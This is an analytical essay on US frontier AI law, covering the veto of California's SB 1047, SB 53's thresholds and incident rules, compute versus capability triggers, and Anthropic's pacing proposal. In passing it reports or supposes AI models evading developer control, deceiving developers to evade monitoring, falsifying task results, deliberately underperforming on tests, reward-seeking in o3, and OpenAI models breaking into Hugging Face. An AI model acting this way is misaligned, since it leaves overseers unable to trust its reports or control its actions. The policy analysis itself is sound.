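Before training, a developer would have had to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and make sure it could shut the model down. The shutdown duty would have applied only to models that companies directly control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), so it would not have covered open-weight copies on other people's computers. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and testing, the developer would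 have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Examples were mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, also lists annual audits and incident reports within 72 hours.

Unlike Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, the bill also contained a ban. A developer could not release a model or deploy it internally if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The wording resembles the test in US toxic substances law. The bill would have covered models with large training runs whatever their uses, but the ban depended on risk.

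Neither SB 1047 nor Colorado's first AI law took effect. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech had predicted that the two would become a de facto standard for the United States if SB 1047 was signed.

### Newsom's veto and the reply

Newsom (2024) made two main objections in the veto message of 29 September, and they have different implications. The first was that cost and compute are poor guides to danger. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous as large ones or more so, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. This is a criticism of the bill's proxy for hazard, and on its own it is a reason to find a better proxy and perhaps to cover more models.

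Newsom's other objection was that the bill did not consider how a system was used, such as whether it was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He said the bill would apply stringent standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them.

This objection is less persuasive against a bill about mass casualties than it would be against a law on hiring discrimination, where the harm depends on the job the software does. A person who asks a chatbot at home for help with growing a pathogen isn't in a high-risk environment, and the chatbot makes no critical decision and handles no sensitive data. SB 1047 also wouldn't have regulated basic functions one by one. Its duties would have fallen on the developer, so a shop that used a covered model to write adverts would have had none.

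The duties could still have affected ordinary users indirectly. Developers might have raised prices or held back useful models, and critics worried that companies would stop publishing open weights to avoid liability for how others used them. Newsom had warned earlier that month that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", according to CBS News.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, responded that companies' voluntary safety commitments are not enforceable and that the veto left developers of an extremely powerful technology without binding restrictions from US policymakers. That is a good argument for having a law, but Newsom had agreed that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. Wiener's response doesn't settle whether a law should select models by compute.

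### SB 53

Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on a replacement. In July 2025 Wiener expanded another bill, SB 53, to follow their recommendations, according to the press release *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 has the same compute threshold as SB 1047. A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its developer is a "frontier developer". According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a developer also qualifies if it has started training and intends to use that much compute. The heaviest duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

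The duties concern catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
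- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The second and third could both result from misalignment, so SB 53 deals with misaligned behaviour fairly directly, but only where the possible harm is enormous. It would probably not cover a model that quietly falsified the results of its tasks.

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards it applies if they could. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

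SB 53 contains no ban like the one in SB 1047. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning. AI changes so fast that early rules may be bad, but late rules may leave people unprotected. SB 53 therefore lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check and lawmakers can use later. This resembles the early stages of chemical regulation, when an agency collects data before it decides what to restrict. California's approach works only if the companies collect and report the right data.

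Legislators narrowed SB 53 before passing it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and raised the revenue test from $100 million, among other changes. They also exempted risks from information that is publicly available in substantially the same form, which builds a limited version of marginal risk into the law.

### What depends on the model and what on its deployment

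SB 53 combines facts about the model, the company and the way the model is used.

| Element of SB 53 | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| More than 10^26 operations | The model |
| Revenue above $500 million | The developer |
| Catastrophic risk | What the model can do, what it tends to do and how much harm could follow |
| Safety framework | The model's capabilities and safeguards, before release or extensive internal use |
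| Report on a new model | Release to people outside the company |
| Incident report | An event involving the model |

The revenue test measures neither hazard nor exposure. If a start-up with $50 million in revenue trains the same model as a company with $5 billion, the model is equally hazardous, but the start-up has lighter duties. Revenue may be a rough guide to how many people use a company's models, and the test spares small firms some paperwork. It works badly for a new company that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue.

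SB 53 also covers internal use, although parts of the table concern only release. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risk from its staff's use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The company must also send summaries of its assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The public doesn't see these summaries, but officials can learn from them about a dangerous model that the company never releases.

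The rules on incidents are much weaker. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Theft of a model's weights and loss of control of a model count only if they result in death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The only other incident that counts is harm from an actual catastrophe.

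When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, California said the incident didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) in Mission Local. Wiener told Mission Local that Newsom should have signed the original bill. A break-in that injures nobody is still strong evidence of a hazard, as a tumour in a rat is. An incident rule that waits for deaths or injuries will miss most of this evidence. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). In November, the Governor of California announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

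New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-model laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Congress could override all three states' laws through pre-emption. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that pre-emption should be "surgical", displacing state rules only on the safety functions that a federal law covers.

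### Training compute as a sign of danger

Two years after the veto, Newsom's doubts about compute look well founded. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He adds that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high, and that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. These Claude models are general-purpose models from a leading developer, whereas Newsom had expected the danger below the threshold to come from small, specialized models.

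Under SB 53, a model's training compute includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer adds later. If Anthropic's figure had left out later training, some of the 2026 Claude models might still have crossed the threshold. But *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes it. Most of these models therefore seem not to be "frontier models" in California.

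Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, since training one model above the threshold is enough. Another LessWrong user replied to the post that training the largest models, such as Claude Mythos, may well have taken more than 10^26 operations. But the framework and release reports that SB 53 requires concern only frontier models, so Anthropic doesn't have to assess a smaller Claude model in the same way, even if that model is better at hacking than a rival's model above the threshold.

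The gap will widen as training becomes more efficient. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a quarter every year, and that a dangerous ability takes 2 × 10^26 operations in 2026:

| Year | Operations needed | Above California's 10^26? | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 2027 | 5 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2028 | 1.25 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
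| 2029 | 3.1 × 10^24 | No | No |

The 2029 model is as dangerous as the 2026 one, unless defences have improved. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal law with a lower threshold of 10^25, as Quartz (2026) reported. This tenfold reduction would delay the problem by about 20 months at the assumed rate of progress. The proposal would also partly fix the problem with the revenue test, because it would cover companies that earn over $500 million from AI *or* spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

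California can't quickly change which models SB 53 covers. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, but no California agency can do the same under SB 53. The Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature, once a year, and the State of California lists the first report as due by 1 January 2027. According to the Assembly's analysis, an earlier draft would have let the attorney general change by regulation who the law covers. SB 1047 would also have let an agency lower its compute threshold, but not its $100 million cost test, which an efficient training run might not meet.

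Compute is still useful. Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and developers know how much they will use before training starts. It may now be a better indicator of which companies can build dangerous models than of which models are dangerous. A law could therefore require any company that has trained one very large model to test all of its new general-purpose models, including the cheaper ones.

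Chemical regulators also rely on a convenient number. REACH requires more safety data as a company makes or imports more tonnes of a chemical each year. But tonnage is a proxy for exposure, and a tonne is the same quantity every year, while the hazard associated with 10^26 operations changes from year to year.

### Triggers based on capability

Legislators could instead apply the heavier duties to any model that passes certain tests, such as breaking into a realistic copy of a company's network. The duties would then cover a capable model that was cheap to train, but not a weak one that was expensive to train. This approach is also closer to how toxicologists identify hazards, because they test for the harmful effect itself.

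However, a developer can test saved copies of a model during training but not earlier, so a duty to secure the model before training can't depend on a capability test. Test results also depend on the testers' skill and the tools they give the model. A company that benefits from a low score has little reason to try hard to get a high one, and the model may do badly on purpose.

Good tests are also becoming harder to make. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a study by the evaluator METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that abilities relevant to AI research are increasing quickly and getting harder to measure. If a model solves every task in a test, its score gives only a lower bound on its ability. This matters less for a legal trigger than for research, because a trigger depends only on whether the model has crossed a threshold. But it is a serious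 problem if the threshold lies beyond the hardest available task.

Some developers have proposed a measure that falls between compute and capability tests. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how badly the model predicts:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives each correct token a probability of one in eight, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, the same uncertainty as a choice among eight equally likely options. Unlike compute, loss reflects improvements in algorithms, because a more efficient model predicts text better for the same number of operations.

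Kaplan describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for companies to set common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan supports shared measures but warns of drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text, because some text is easier to predict.

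Pretraining loss would also miss the growth in reward-seeking during o3's reinforcement learning, because it was the same for the early and late checkpoints. Compute would barely distinguish two models of similar size, even if their propensities were very different. Officials could use any of these measures to choose which models to examine for misalignment, but not as a substitute for examining them.

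### Amodei's proposal to act before deployment

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants federal law to require that examination. In June 2026 Amodei compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and wrote that the government should block or reverse their release if they fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and proposes five principles for legislation:

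1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
3. Independent evaluators must work inside the companies, with access like that of employees.
4. "Speed limits" must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models without human oversight.
5. Government must be able to pace the frontier, including by blocking risky training.

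Amodei opposes stopping or pausing AI development altogether because he considers it neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that the size of the risk depends on choices such as how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something seems wrong. Developers make all of these choices before release, and several concern the model itself, so a law that applied only to uses would do little about them.

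The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The model's capability would trigger the wait, and no one would have to show that the model is misaligned. But the restriction covers only one use, AI research, so it limits one kind of exposure. EPA's 2024 rule on methylene chloride similarly combined a finding about the chemical as a whole with different restrictions on different uses.

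According to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. If a company produces a much stronger model every 120 days, a 14-day wait leaves 106 days for each model to work on its successor, while a 90-day wait leaves only 30.

A longer wait also allows more testing. Suppose evaluators run 1,000 independent tasks a day and see no serious misbehaviour. The true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1 in 4,700 after 14 days, or about 1 in 30,000 after 90 days. But more tasks of the same kind won't reveal misalignment that appears only with a cue the tasks don't include. Evaluators inside the company may help more here, because they could look for cues in the training data and ask staff about odd results.

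Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, for National Review, that the proposal has been poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to serve itself, for example by making compliance too expensive for new competitors.

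Anthropic does have such an interest. A large company can afford auditors and resident evaluators more easily than a small one. Anthropic has also begun to follow several of the principles, so it would have less to change than its rivals. And if Congress relied on Anthropic's advice to set the thresholds, a regulated company would be helping to decide where regulation starts.

On the other hand, Anthropic's June proposal would exempt companies with modest revenue and research budgets, and a speed limit would most constrain the fastest developers, which now include Anthropic. Anthropic's stake in the rules, like Syngenta's in pesticide rules, is a reason to check its arguments. The charge of capture is a strong reason to keep the companies from writing the tests or choosing the length of the wait, but a weak reason to leave unreleased models unexamined, since the break-in at Hugging Face happened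 regardless of what Anthropic stands to gain.
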